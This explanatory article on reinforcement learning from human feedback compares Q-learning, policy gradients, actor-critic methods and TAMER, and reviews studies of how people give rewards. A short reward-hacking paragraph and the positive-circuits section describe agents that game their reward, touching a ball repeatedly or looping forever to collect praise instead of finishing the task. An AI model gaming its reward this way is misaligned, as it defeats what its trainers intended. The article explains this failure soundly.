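# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in interactive settings: Q-learning and policy gradients compared

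## Background: two ways to learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a chatbot, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after an action, and training changes the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. Often a program computes the reward, for instance from the score in a game, but in reinforcement learning from human feedback it comes from people. A trainer may press a button while watching a robot, raters may compare two recorded answers from a chatbot, or users may accept or ignore what a product offers.

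Two families of algorithms learn behaviour from reward. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will lead to, and the agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods directly adjust the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. The basic versions are more than thirty years old, but their ideas are still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes classical value learning as central to modern systems. Deep Q-networks, for example, replace a table of estimates with a neural network but keep the same kind of learning target.

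### The loop of state, action and reward

In a simple example, a cart moves along a corridor of three squares, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a storeroom beyond square 1 and a charging dock beyond square 3. At each step the cart moves one square left or right. Reaching the dock earns a reward of +1, and every other move earns 0. The run ends when the cart enters the dock or the storeroom. Murphy (2024) works through a corridor of the same shape in *Reinforcement Learning*.

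The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (here the squares), a set of actions (left and right), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. For example, knowing how the cart reached square 2 doesn't help predict where a move right from there will lead. The cart starts without the probabilities or rewards and has to learn from what happens when it moves.

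What it should maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, the direct route from square 1 brings rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. A cart that takes two extra steps gets 0.9⁴, about 0.66, so discounting favors faster routes. If γ = 1, a late arrival at the dock counts as much as an early one. If γ = 0, the agent is myopic, meaning that only the immediate reward counts, so moving right from square 3 is worth 1 and every other move is worth 0.

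Murphy offers another interpretation of γ, in which the interaction is assumed to end with probability 1 − γ at each step. A robot that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 then looks about two seconds ahead.

The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it in a given state and then following a given policy. Under the best policy in the corridor, which always moves right, the Q-values for moving right are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in squares 1, 2 and 3, and those for moving left are 0, 0.73 and 0.81. An agent needs only these six numbers to act optimally, because it can choose the action with the larger Q-value in its current square.

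### Q-learning

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, according to Royal Holloway, University of London. The method is based on a consistency condition. Under the best policy, an action's Q-value must equal its immediate reward plus γ times the Q-value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Moving right from square 2 gives a reward of 0 and leads to square 3, where the best action has a Q-value of 1, so moving right has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

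An agent that does not know the probabilities cannot compute that average, but it can sample it. It takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in state s′, and treats r + γ max Q(s′,a′) as a target, where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Then it moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the target:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The learning rate α sets how much each experience changes the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the target and the old estimate. When a run ends, no more reward can follow, so the maximum is 0.

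Suppose all estimates start at 0 and α = 0.2. The cart moves right from square 3, reaches the dock and receives +1. The target is 1, the error is 1, and the Q-value goes from 0 to 0.2. Now let the cart start each run in square 1 and go straight to the dock. The estimates for moving right develop like this:

| After run | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.360 |
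| 3 | 0.006 | 0.094 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.163 | 0.590 |
| Limit | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

With each run, the reward affects the estimate one square further back. In run 2, the move from square 2 brought no reward, yet its estimate rose because the target included the estimate for square 3. Learning one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn after every step, without waiting for the end of the run, but an error in one state's estimate can spread to the estimates for states that lead to it.

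The table covers only the case where the cart happens to go right. A cart that always picked the action with the highest estimate might never find out what else is in the corridor, so it has to explore. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Boltzmann exploration gives every action a probability that grows with its estimate, so it tries promising alternatives more often than unpromising ones.

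Q-learning's target uses the value of the best action in the next state, whatever the agent does there, so exploration does not distort what the method learns. This makes Q-learning off-policy, meaning that it can learn about the best policy from behaviour that another policy produced. Singh et al. explain that off-policy algorithms may use hypothetical actions in their updates, while on-policy algorithms learn strictly from the actions they carry out. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, point out that the experiences need not form a continuous sequence. An agent can store old steps and learn from them repeatedly, or learn from the logs of a system that people controlled.

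Sarsa, named after the sequence s, a, r, s′, a′, is an on-policy counterpart to Q-learning. It replaces the maximum in Q-learning's target with the Q-value of the action the agent takes next. If after run 3 the cart moves from square 2 to square 3 and then randomly steps left, Sarsa's target for the first move is 0, while Q-learning's is 0.9 × 0.488 = 0.44.

Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning finds the true Q-values of the best policy with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must also shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A constant α of 0.2 does not meet this last condition, and if the rewards are noisy, the estimates will keep fluctuating with the most recent rewards.

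The proof also requires a separate table entry for each state and action, which is infeasible when the state is a camera image or a conversation. A neural network can estimate the values instead, but then the guarantee no longer holds. Murphy recounts a classic counterexample with seven states in which every reward is 0, so the correct value of every state is 0, yet the learned parameters grow without limit. This failure requires the combination of approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data.

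### Policy gradients

A policy gradient method stores the policy itself as a function with adjustable parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network, so it needs no table of Q-values. Each update moves θ along the gradient ∇J(θ), the direction in which the expected return J(θ) increases fastest.

Finding it looks impossible at first, since the return depends on how the environment responds and the agent has no model of that. The way out is to write down the probability of a whole run. It is a product: the probability of the starting state, then for each step the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain θ. The environment's terms drop out of the gradient. Rewards that arrived before an action drop out too, since the action cannot have influenced them.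 What remains is the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Qπ(sₜ,aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, Qπ is the Q-value under the current policy, and E is the average over runs of that policy. The factor ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more probable in state s. Following the gradient therefore pushes the policy towards each action the agent takes, in proportion to that action's expected return.

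REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced under that name, is the plainest way to use this. In place of the unknown Q-value it puts the return that actually followed:

θ ← θ + αγᵗGₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The cart is in square 3 again, at the start of a run, and follows a softmax policy. The policy assigns each action a numerical preference, and the action's probability is proportional to e raised to that preference. Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The cart moves right and receives +1. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the preference of the action taken and −0.5 for the other. With α = 0.2, the preferences become +0.1 and −0.1, and the probability of moving right rises from 0.50 to about 0.55.

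With the same reward and learning rate, Q-learning produced an estimate of 0.2. A greedy cart with estimates of 0.2 and 0 now moves right every time, while the softmax cart's behaviour has barely changed. Sutton and three co-authors (1999) named this as an advantage of the direct approach, because small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the policy. However, the greedy cart's abrupt change comes from taking the maximum, not from learning values as such. Boltzmann exploration with a temperature of 1 would also turn the same estimates into a 0.55 probability of moving right.

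The 0.55 figure depends on how the policy is parameterised. If a single logistic weight controls the choice, as in one of the units Williams analysed, the same step gives 0.525. If the algorithm adjusts the probability itself, as in another of those units, the step gives 0.60.

The two families also spread credit differently over a run. If the cart starts in square 1 with even odds in every square and goes straight to the dock, REINFORCE raises the probability of moving right from 0.50 to 0.54 in all three squares. Q-learning changed only the estimate for square 3 after such a run. But if the cart had moved back a square on the way, REINFORCE would have used the final reward to reinforce that move too, and only the average over many runs would show which moves had helped.

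This is why REINFORCE is noisy, and the usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b(s) from the return, so that the update uses Gₜ − b(sₜ). At first glance this ought to distort the gradient. It does not, because the probabilities of all actions in a state always sum to 1, so the pushes that a constant produces cancel:

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

Suppose left and right are equally likely in every square of the corridor. The average return from square 3 is then 1 after a move right and 0.34 after a move left, so the square's value is 0.67. Without a baseline, a move right changes the preference for "right" by 1 × 0.5 = 0.50, and a move left changes it by an average of 0.34 × (−0.5) = −0.17. The mean of the two is 0.165. With a baseline of 0.67, the average changes are 0.33 × 0.5 and −0.33 × (−0.5), which both equal 0.165. The baseline therefore removes the variation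 due to the choice of action without changing the mean. Williams proved that the mean is unchanged for any baseline that does not depend on the action just taken, but the proof is no reason to prefer one such baseline to another.

The difference between an action's Q-value and the value of the state has its own name, the advantage:

A(s,a) = Qπ(s,a) − Vπ(s)

Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. In square 3, the advantage of moving right is +0.33 and that of moving left is −0.33. The advantage averaged over the policy's own choices is always 0. An action's advantage also changes as the policy changes. Once the cart nearly always goes right, the value of square 3 is close to 1 and the advantage of moving right is close to 0, even though the reward at the dock has not changed.

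REINFORCE is on-policy because the policy gradient theorem averages over what the current policy does, and runs from an older policy contain its actions in the wrong proportions. In principle, the agent should therefore collect new experience after each update, which demands more of a person's attention when that experience includes human feedback. Corrections exist for older data, and some policy-based methods are off-policy. Murphy lists several, such as soft actor-critic, that train a policy off-policy with the help of a learned Q-function. Some value-based methods, such as Sarsa, are on-policy. An advantage of policy gradients with neural networks is that, for many common kinds of policy, they provably converge to a local optimum in cases where Q-learning may diverge.

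### Actor-critic methods

A good baseline is the value of the state, and the agent can learn that value by bootstrapping, much as Q-learning does. The result is an actor-critic method: the actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate V of how much return to expect from each state. After each step the critic supplies an error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and both parts learn from it:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

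θ ← θ + αγᵗδ ∇ log π(a|s)

If the critic's values are correct, δ equals the advantage on average. Suppose the cart starts in square 3 again, with V = 0 and even odds. It moves right and receives +1, so δ = 1. The actor's probability of moving right rises from 0.50 to 0.55, as under REINFORCE, and the critic's value for the square rises from 0 to 0.2. The next time this happens, δ is only 0.8, because the critic's value already accounts for part of the reward. The probability rises to 0.585, compared with 0.594 under REINFORCE without a baseline. If the critic predicted the reward fully, δ would be 0 and the actor would not change.

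REINFORCE uses the whole return, which is noisy but unbiased. The critic's one-step estimate is less noisy, but it is biased for as long as the critic is inaccurate. Many implementations compromise by summing several steps of real reward and using the critic to estimate the rest.

In practice, actor-critic methods, which combine policy gradients with a learned value function, have largely replaced plain REINFORCE. Sutton and co-authors noted early on that REINFORCE learns much more slowly than methods with value functions, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) likewise explains that adding a critic makes the learning signal more stable and the algorithm more efficient. Its examples include proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is also used to train language models, usually with a KL penalty that discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy.

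### What the mathematics takes for granted about reward

Every method so far treats the reward as the definition of the task. If the reward describes the task badly, a better algorithm makes the problem worse. Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that the reward's designers did not want. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball, and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

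The convergence results also require the reward to follow a fixed rule. Williams explicitly assumes that the process generating the reward does not change over time, and notes that otherwise the expected reward may depend on the time and on the history of the system. If the reward at the dock fell each week, there would be no single J(θ) to maximize.

The rule must also be Markov, which in the proof by Watkins and Dayan means that the average reward depends only on the current state and action. Many sensible goals do not meet this condition. In an example from Murphy, it is hard to tell from a single moment of play whether a player in the video game Minecraft has sheared a sheep to obtain wool, so researchers who wanted to reward this built a model that looks at a stretch of recent frames. Including more information in the state sometimes solves the problem, but the learner then has to deal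 with a much larger state.

The least obvious assumption is that rewards are meant to be added up. The return is a sum, so two rewards of +1 count for twice as much as one, and a small reward that recurs can outweigh a large one that comes once. This assumption rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. Adding up rewards is natural enough when they come from a dock that supplies charge. A person with a button may break all three assumptions by growing stricter as the cart improves, judging a move in light of earlier ones, or pressing +1 to mean "that was right" with no running total in mind.

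## What human feedback is like as a signal

People can respond to an agent in several ways, and each gives the learning algorithm different information. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers on the subject. They describe a common division between explicit feedback, which a person gives deliberately, and implicit feedback, which a system infers from things like facial expressions, though they find it rather broad. A finer division goes by what reaches the learner:

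| Signal | Example | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time score | A trainer presses a "good" button as a robot turns | Whether the person approves of recent behaviour | Which action the person meant, and what would have been better |
| Comparison | A rater picks the better of two answers | Which one the person prefers | How much better it is, why, and whether either is any good |
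| Correction or takeover | A driver grabs the wheel of a self-driving car | What the person would do instead | Whether the rest of the drive was good or just tolerable |
| Written comment | "Too long, and the date is wrong" | What is wrong, and often why | A number to learn from |
| Trace of use | A programmer accepts a suggested line of code | What someone did with the output in real work | Whether they checked it, and what they would have liked more |

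Scoring an agent's behavior is easier for a person than demonstrating the task or giving advice. Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that some tasks, such as piloting a simulated helicopter, are too hard for most people to demonstrate, but a person who can't do the task may still be able to judge how well an agent does it. They add that a trainer sometimes knows that an agent did badly without knowing exactly why, which makes advice harder to give than a score.

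Metz and colleagues note that comparisons are now so common that many people use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean learning from preferences between pairs. They consider comparisons a very limited way for people to express themselves. A choice between two answers also doesn't include a numerical reward, so the algorithm needs a statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, to turn choices into rewards.

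Human feedback can enter the algorithm at different points. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021), scores usually change the reward function, advice about actions can change the policy or steer exploration, and demonstrations can supply starting values for the value function. Some algorithms treat the label "bad" as a low reward, while others remove the action from the agent's options in that state.

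### Delay and credit assignment

Real-time scores arrive late, because a person has to notice what the agent did, judge it and press a button while the agent keeps acting. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work by Knox that puts the delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot in the 2017 paper made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it would make 6 to 24 more decisions before the feedback came.

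With slower agents this hardly matters. Knox and Stone concluded that people can label individual actions when they are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) had people train an agent to play Tetris, where each action placed a whole piece. Any button press while the next piece was falling counted towards the previous placement.

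A faster agent has to guess which actions a press refers to. Knox and Stone dealt with this in TAMER, a framework in which the agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction. TAMER assumes a probability distribution for the delay and gives each recent action credit equal to the probability that the feedback was meant for it. *Deep TAMER* (2017), a version with neural networks, writes this as

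w = ∫ f(t) dt, for t from t₃ − t₂ to t₃ − t₁

where the action lasts from t₁ to t₂, the feedback comes at t₃, and f is the assumed density of the delay.

Suppose a cart makes one move per second and the trainer presses the button just as a move ends. *Deep TAMER* uses a uniform distribution between 0.2 and 4 seconds. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which applied TAMER to spoken feedback, uses a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28. If the second parameter is a scale in seconds, the average delay is 0.56 seconds. The two distributions divide the credit very differently:

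| Time of the move before the press | Uniform, 0.2–4 s | Gamma (2.0, 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 s | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| 1–2 s | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 2–3 s | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 3–4 s | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Under the uniform distribution, the latest move gets less credit than each of the three before it. The gamma distribution fits a trainer who reacts within 0.8 seconds much better, although the uniform one allows for a trainer who waits to see how a manoeuvre turns out. There is little evidence for either. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces TAMER's delay model to research on how long people take to respond in visual search tasks, which differ from judging a robot. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the best choice of distribution as unclear and largely unexplored.

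Systems also differ in how they use the credit. The spoken-feedback system multiplies the feedback by the credit, so after a press of +1 the agent learns that the latest move was worth 0.87 and the one before it 0.12. *Deep TAMER* instead labels both moves +1 and uses the credit to set how much each label counts in training. If an action often comes just before a praised one, its predicted feedback stays near 0.12 with multiplication but drifts towards +1 with weighting, unless the trainer also criticises it at other times.

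Policy gradient methods can spread feedback with an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that fades over time. At each step the agent updates the trace e and then applies any feedback h to everything in it:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(a|s)

θ ← θ + αhe

With λ = 0.95 and a decision every 33 milliseconds, an action from half a second ago counts for a little under half as much as the latest one. To allow for reaction time, MacGlashan and colleagues add each action to the trace only after a fixed number of steps. They also keep several traces with different values of λ, so the trainer can choose whether a press applies to the last moment or to a longer stretch. Unlike TAMER's credit, which adds up to 1, a trace applies the feedback again to each action. With λ = 0.95 the weights can total up to 20, so a single press can change the policy a lot. Q-learning and Sarsa also have versions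 with traces.

Ignoring the delay in human feedback can cancel its benefit. The maze experiments in *DQN-TAMER* (2018) added human feedback to the reward of a deep Q-network. The network learned better than one without feedback when the feedback came immediately, but performed about the same when it came late. A combined system, which kept a separate model of the human feedback alongside the Q-values, performed best with unreliable feedback.

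### Guidance and praise

Even feedback that is credited to the right action may not be a judgement of that action. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie used ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.75. Participants could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about it, but the algorithm treated both kinds of reward the same.

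All but one of the participants taught Sophie the task, but many used the reward to tell her what to do next, even though the instructions described it as feedback. For eight participants, fewer than half of the rewards aimed at an object concerned the object Sophie had last used. The clearest cases were rewards for an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, which 15 of the 18 participants gave. An empty bowl or tray on the shelf is not progress on the task, so the researchers interpreted these rewards as hints to pick it up.

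Q-learning has no way to represent a hint. If Sophie puts the eggs down in the wrong place and the participant then rewards the bowl to suggest picking it up, Q-learning raises its estimate for misplacing the eggs. A policy gradient method would likewise make the misplacement more probable. The remedy for both is a better interface. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in a companion paper also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, modified the robot to use guidance, and its learning improved significantly on several measures in a second user study. People also use rewards to encourage the learner. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, cite later work by Thomaz and Breazeal in which a separate encouragement button made people less likely to use the feedback channel for that purpose.

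The kitchen study also found that people praise more than they criticise. On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, which counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial suspicion that people praised more because Sophie improved. Some participants said in interviews that they thought praise would work better. Criticism may also have seemed pointless, since a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to a single negative reward.

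This bias is a problem for an agent that adds up rewards, because it may find a positive circuit, a loop in which it collects praise forever without finishing the task. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) found that the general positivity of human reward causes problems even in tasks with no end point.

### Tapering, silence and disagreement

People may stop rewarding an agent that learns well. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes a software agent, Cobot, in a text-based virtual world with several hundred regular users. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. It learned with a variant of the policy gradient method. Users could reward or punish it explicitly, and Cobot also counted everyday gestures such as a hug or a spank as weaker signals.

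Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 3,171 of them, about 5%, drew feedback. Cobot learned what its most dedicated trainers wanted, even though the average reward fell over time, which would normally mean that learning had failed. One trainer, "User M", liked roll calls, a word game in which people sign up to a statement, and the policy learned for this user chose them with a probability of 0.99. "User S" preferred comments on the mood in the room, which Cobot chose with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 under random choice. Both users gave less feedback as the experiment went on. Isbell and colleagues concluded that satisfied users see no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour. They also thought that users' tastes changed because they got bored with actions they had once enjoyed.

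Users M and S wanted different things, and averaging their feedback would have suited neither. Averaging would also have favored whoever gave the most feedback. User M responded to nearly a fifth of all the actions that drew feedback, while 218 of the 254 people who gave any responded to 20 actions or fewer. Cobot therefore learned separately for each user and combined the results for whoever was in the room. This only works if the agent knows who is giving the feedback. Metz and colleagues argue more broadly that when people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences, there may be no true reward function to estimate.

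Feedback can also increase during training. In the kitchen study, the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall. Participants said they gave more once they realised it was helping. Their training lasted a single session, whereas Cobot's lasted months, so feedback may typically rise early in training and taper off later. In the Tetris study, Knox and colleagues had the agent choose moves it had rated lower whenever a trainer's feedback became less frequent. This increased the overall amount of feedback, which suggests that trainers who go quiet will still respond when something goes wrong. It was unclear whether the agent learned more as a result.

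If people often stop responding when they are satisfied, the designer has to decide how the algorithm should treat silence. One choice is to treat it as a reward of 0, which affects the two families of algorithms differently. In a myopic agent, Q-learning with α = 0.2 lowers an action's estimated value from 0.6 to 0.48 after one silent response, so the agent gradually unlearns actions that the trainer has stopped praising. Plain REINFORCE multiplies its update by the return, so a return of 0 changes nothing, but with a baseline of 0.5, silence has the same effect as a reward of −0.5 without a baseline. TAMER skips the update when the trainer is silent because, as Knox and Stone explain, the trainer may be distracted or may have left, satisfied with the result.

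Cederborg and colleagues tested different ways of interpreting silence with 26 people who judged videos of the game Pac-Man and were silent about 30% of the time on average. The researchers used the judgements to adjust the action choices of a Q-learning agent, which learned better when silence counted as approval. This held even for people who had been told that the agent would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the result may depend more on the videos than on the people. The videos showed fairly good play, and labelling every action "good" also worked better than labelling every action "bad". With videos of poor play, counting silence as approval might impair learning.

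### The virtual-dog experiment

Feedback may taper because trainers get tired, or because they compare each action with what they have come to expect from the agent. Knox and Stone guessed in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but they did not test this. Such feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that its sign or size depends on how the agent has been behaving as well as on the action itself.

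MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk across a grid to a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the instructions, participants learned which kind of dog they had and saw examples of all three.

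After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. "Do nothing" was 0. The dog made three runs, but its behaviour followed a script and the feedback had no effect on it. In the first two runs a participant saw bad, alright or good behaviour, depending on the group. In the third run the dog was always alright. The researchers compared the responses to the first step of that run, which was identical in all three groups:

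| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to reward the step, while people in the other two groups tended to punish it. The first group differed significantly from each of the other two, but those two did not differ significantly from each other. No fixed reward for that state and action can reproduce these responses, since the average response to the same step was +9.8 in one group and −18.3 in another. A learner could predict them only if its state included the dog's earlier behaviour.

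Feedback that changes with the learner's behaviour can still be useful. A trainer who praises a dog for taking a detour after it has run through the green squares, and later criticises the same detour, is leading the dog towards the shortest route. MacGlashan and colleagues note that behaviour analysts teach this technique to animal trainers. They argue that human feedback is modelled well by the advantage, which compares an action with the agent's current behaviour, and they built an actor-critic algorithm called COACH on that idea.

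The ratings only partly match the advantage. If a dog always takes a certain step, the advantage of that step is 0, so participants with a consistently alright dog should have left the slider near the middle. Instead they gave −18.3. Participants whose good dog had got worse should have been the harshest, but their average was milder. People also seem to have applied an absolute standard, by which a detour is a mistake no matter what came before.

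The script may also explain the result. To participants who had punished a bad dog for two runs, the third run looked like obedience, while an alright dog that took the same detour for the third time looked as if it wasn't listening. Participants may have been rewarding the dog's response to their training as much as its improvement. An experiment where the dog improved at random, without any earlier feedback from the participant, could separate the two.

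The experiment is good evidence that feedback can depend on the agent's policy, but it covers one step of one small task, and training a dog with treats and shocks encourages people to think like animal trainers. The participants also knew exactly how the dog had behaved before. A trainer who has watched a robot all afternoon, or someone who uses the same chatbot every day, also knows the agent's past behaviour. A rater who sees two answers from an unfamiliar model has little past behaviour to compare them with, so the effect could be much weaker for such raters.

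## Treating feedback as reward to be accumulated

The simplest way to learn from a trainer is to pass each button press to a reinforcement learning algorithm as the reward. The algorithm then searches for behaviour that maximises the return, here the discounted sum of praise. Because trainers tend to praise more than they criticise, the agent may end up in a positive circuit, a repeating loop of behaviour that earns net praise, instead of reaching the goal.

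### A loop worth more than the goal

Suppose a trainer is teaching the cart from the first section to reach its dock, and gives +1 for every move right and −0.5 for every move left. The cart is in square 3, one move from the dock. Moving right brings +1 and ends the run, for a return of 1. But the cart could also step back to square 2 for −0.5 and then forward again for +1. This takes two moves and puts the cart back where it started, so the value L of doing it forever satisfies

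L = −0.5 + γ + γ²L

which gives L = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²).

| γ | Return from finishing | Return from looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The trainer sensibly praises moves towards the dock and criticises moves away from it. But when the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.82, the discounted sum of this feedback is higher for looping than for finishing. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) calls this the positive circuits problem.

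The trainer could try to make docking worth more than looping. At γ = 0.99 this would take 25 presses of the "good" button when the cart enters the dock, and at γ = 1 no finite number would be enough. Harsher criticism works better. If a step back earns −1 instead of −0.5, looping at γ = 0.99 is worth about −0.5. But the trainer would have to make sure that no loop in the task has a positive total reward, and Knox and Stone suspect that people would find this very unnatural.

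Changing the algorithm doesn't help. Suppose a cart trained by policy gradient always moves right from square 2, and moves right from square 3 with probability p. At γ = 0.99, its expected return is 1.05 when p is 0.9, 1.46 when p is 0.5 and 24.6 when p is 0. The gradient therefore makes entering the dock less probable, whatever p is. Both families of algorithms tend towards the loop because looping is the best behaviour under this reward.

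### TAMER and VI-TAMER

One solution is to stop adding feedback up. With γ = 0, moving right from square 3 is worth +1 and moving left is worth −0.5, so the cart enters the dock. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, works this way because it treats each button press only as a label for recent behaviour.

When feedback h arrives, TAMER first gives each recent action its share of the credit, cₜ. It then adjusts a model that predicts feedback from a numerical description f(s,a) of the state and action. In the original linear version, the prediction for an action is w·f(s,a), where w is a list of weights, and the update is

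x = Σₜ cₜ f(sₜ,aₜ)

w ← w + α(h − w·x)x

Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback in its current state.

In the corridor, the model can have one weight for each combination of square and move, so that each weight is the predicted feedback for that combination. Suppose all weights are 0, α is 0.2, and the cart moves right from square 1 and then from square 2. The trainer presses +1, and the credit is 0.12 for the first move and 0.87 for the second. The model predicted 0, so the error is 1, and the two weights rise to 0.024 and 0.174. The next time the cart is in square 2, it moves right, because the model predicts 0.174 for moving right and 0 for moving left. TAMER's target contains only the feedback, whereas Q-learning would have added γ times the best estimate for the next square.

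Since only the ranking of the predictions matters, a trainer who is equally generous about every action does no harm once the agent has tried them all. But before then, if the model's predictions start at 0 and a generous trainer gives a mediocre action +0.2, a greedy agent will keep choosing it over actions it has never tried. Knox and Stone argue that a good trainer prevents this by punishing an unwanted action until its prediction drops below that of another. They accept that the agent needs some other way to explore if the trainer doesn't know about a better action.

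In Knox and Stone's tests of TAMER, people's feedback gave agents a fast start but not the best final performance. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. The researchers' own Sarsa agent reached only about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Methods that search directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games to do so. In mountain car, where a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one, 19 people trained agents that started better than Sarsa agents. A Sarsa agent tuned for longer training caught up after about five episodes.

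*Deep TAMER* uses a neural network to extend the method to states with many dimensions, such as images. The agent still learns only from the trainer's labels, not from the game's score.

VI-TAMER puts the future back in. It learns TAMER's feedback model, written Ĥ here, but uses the predictions as rewards and plans ahead with them. The planning method is value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state:

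V(s) ← maxₐ [ Ĥ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching each one. VI-TAMER requires these probabilities in advance, whereas Q-learning does not. With γ = 0, VI-TAMER chooses the same actions as TAMER. In a small task, it can update all the values many times between actions, so its behaviour is almost always close to optimal for the current feedback model. This makes it useful for experiments, because if the agent fails, the likely cause is the objective rather than how well the agent optimizes it.

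### What happened as γ approached 1

Knox and Stone's 2014 article describes two studies of episodic tasks, which end when the agent reaches the goal. The first reused feedback from the 19 people who had trained mountain-car agents. Knox and Stone fitted a feedback model to each person's training session, froze it, and used its predictions as rewards for a version of Sarsa, which they ran with 15 different discount factors. Each agent practised for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps.

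With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance over the final 500 episodes, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The researchers watched five of the agents trained with γ = 1, and each repeated roughly the same circuit.

The feedback was the same at every discount factor, so differences in feedback can't explain why performance collapsed. However, the people who gave it were training a TAMER agent, which maximized only immediate feedback. They might have given different feedback to an agent that also took future feedback into account.

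The second study dealt with this by having people train the agents live. Participants on Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. They pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1. Each person trained a VI-TAMER agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped after five visits to the water or 300 moves.

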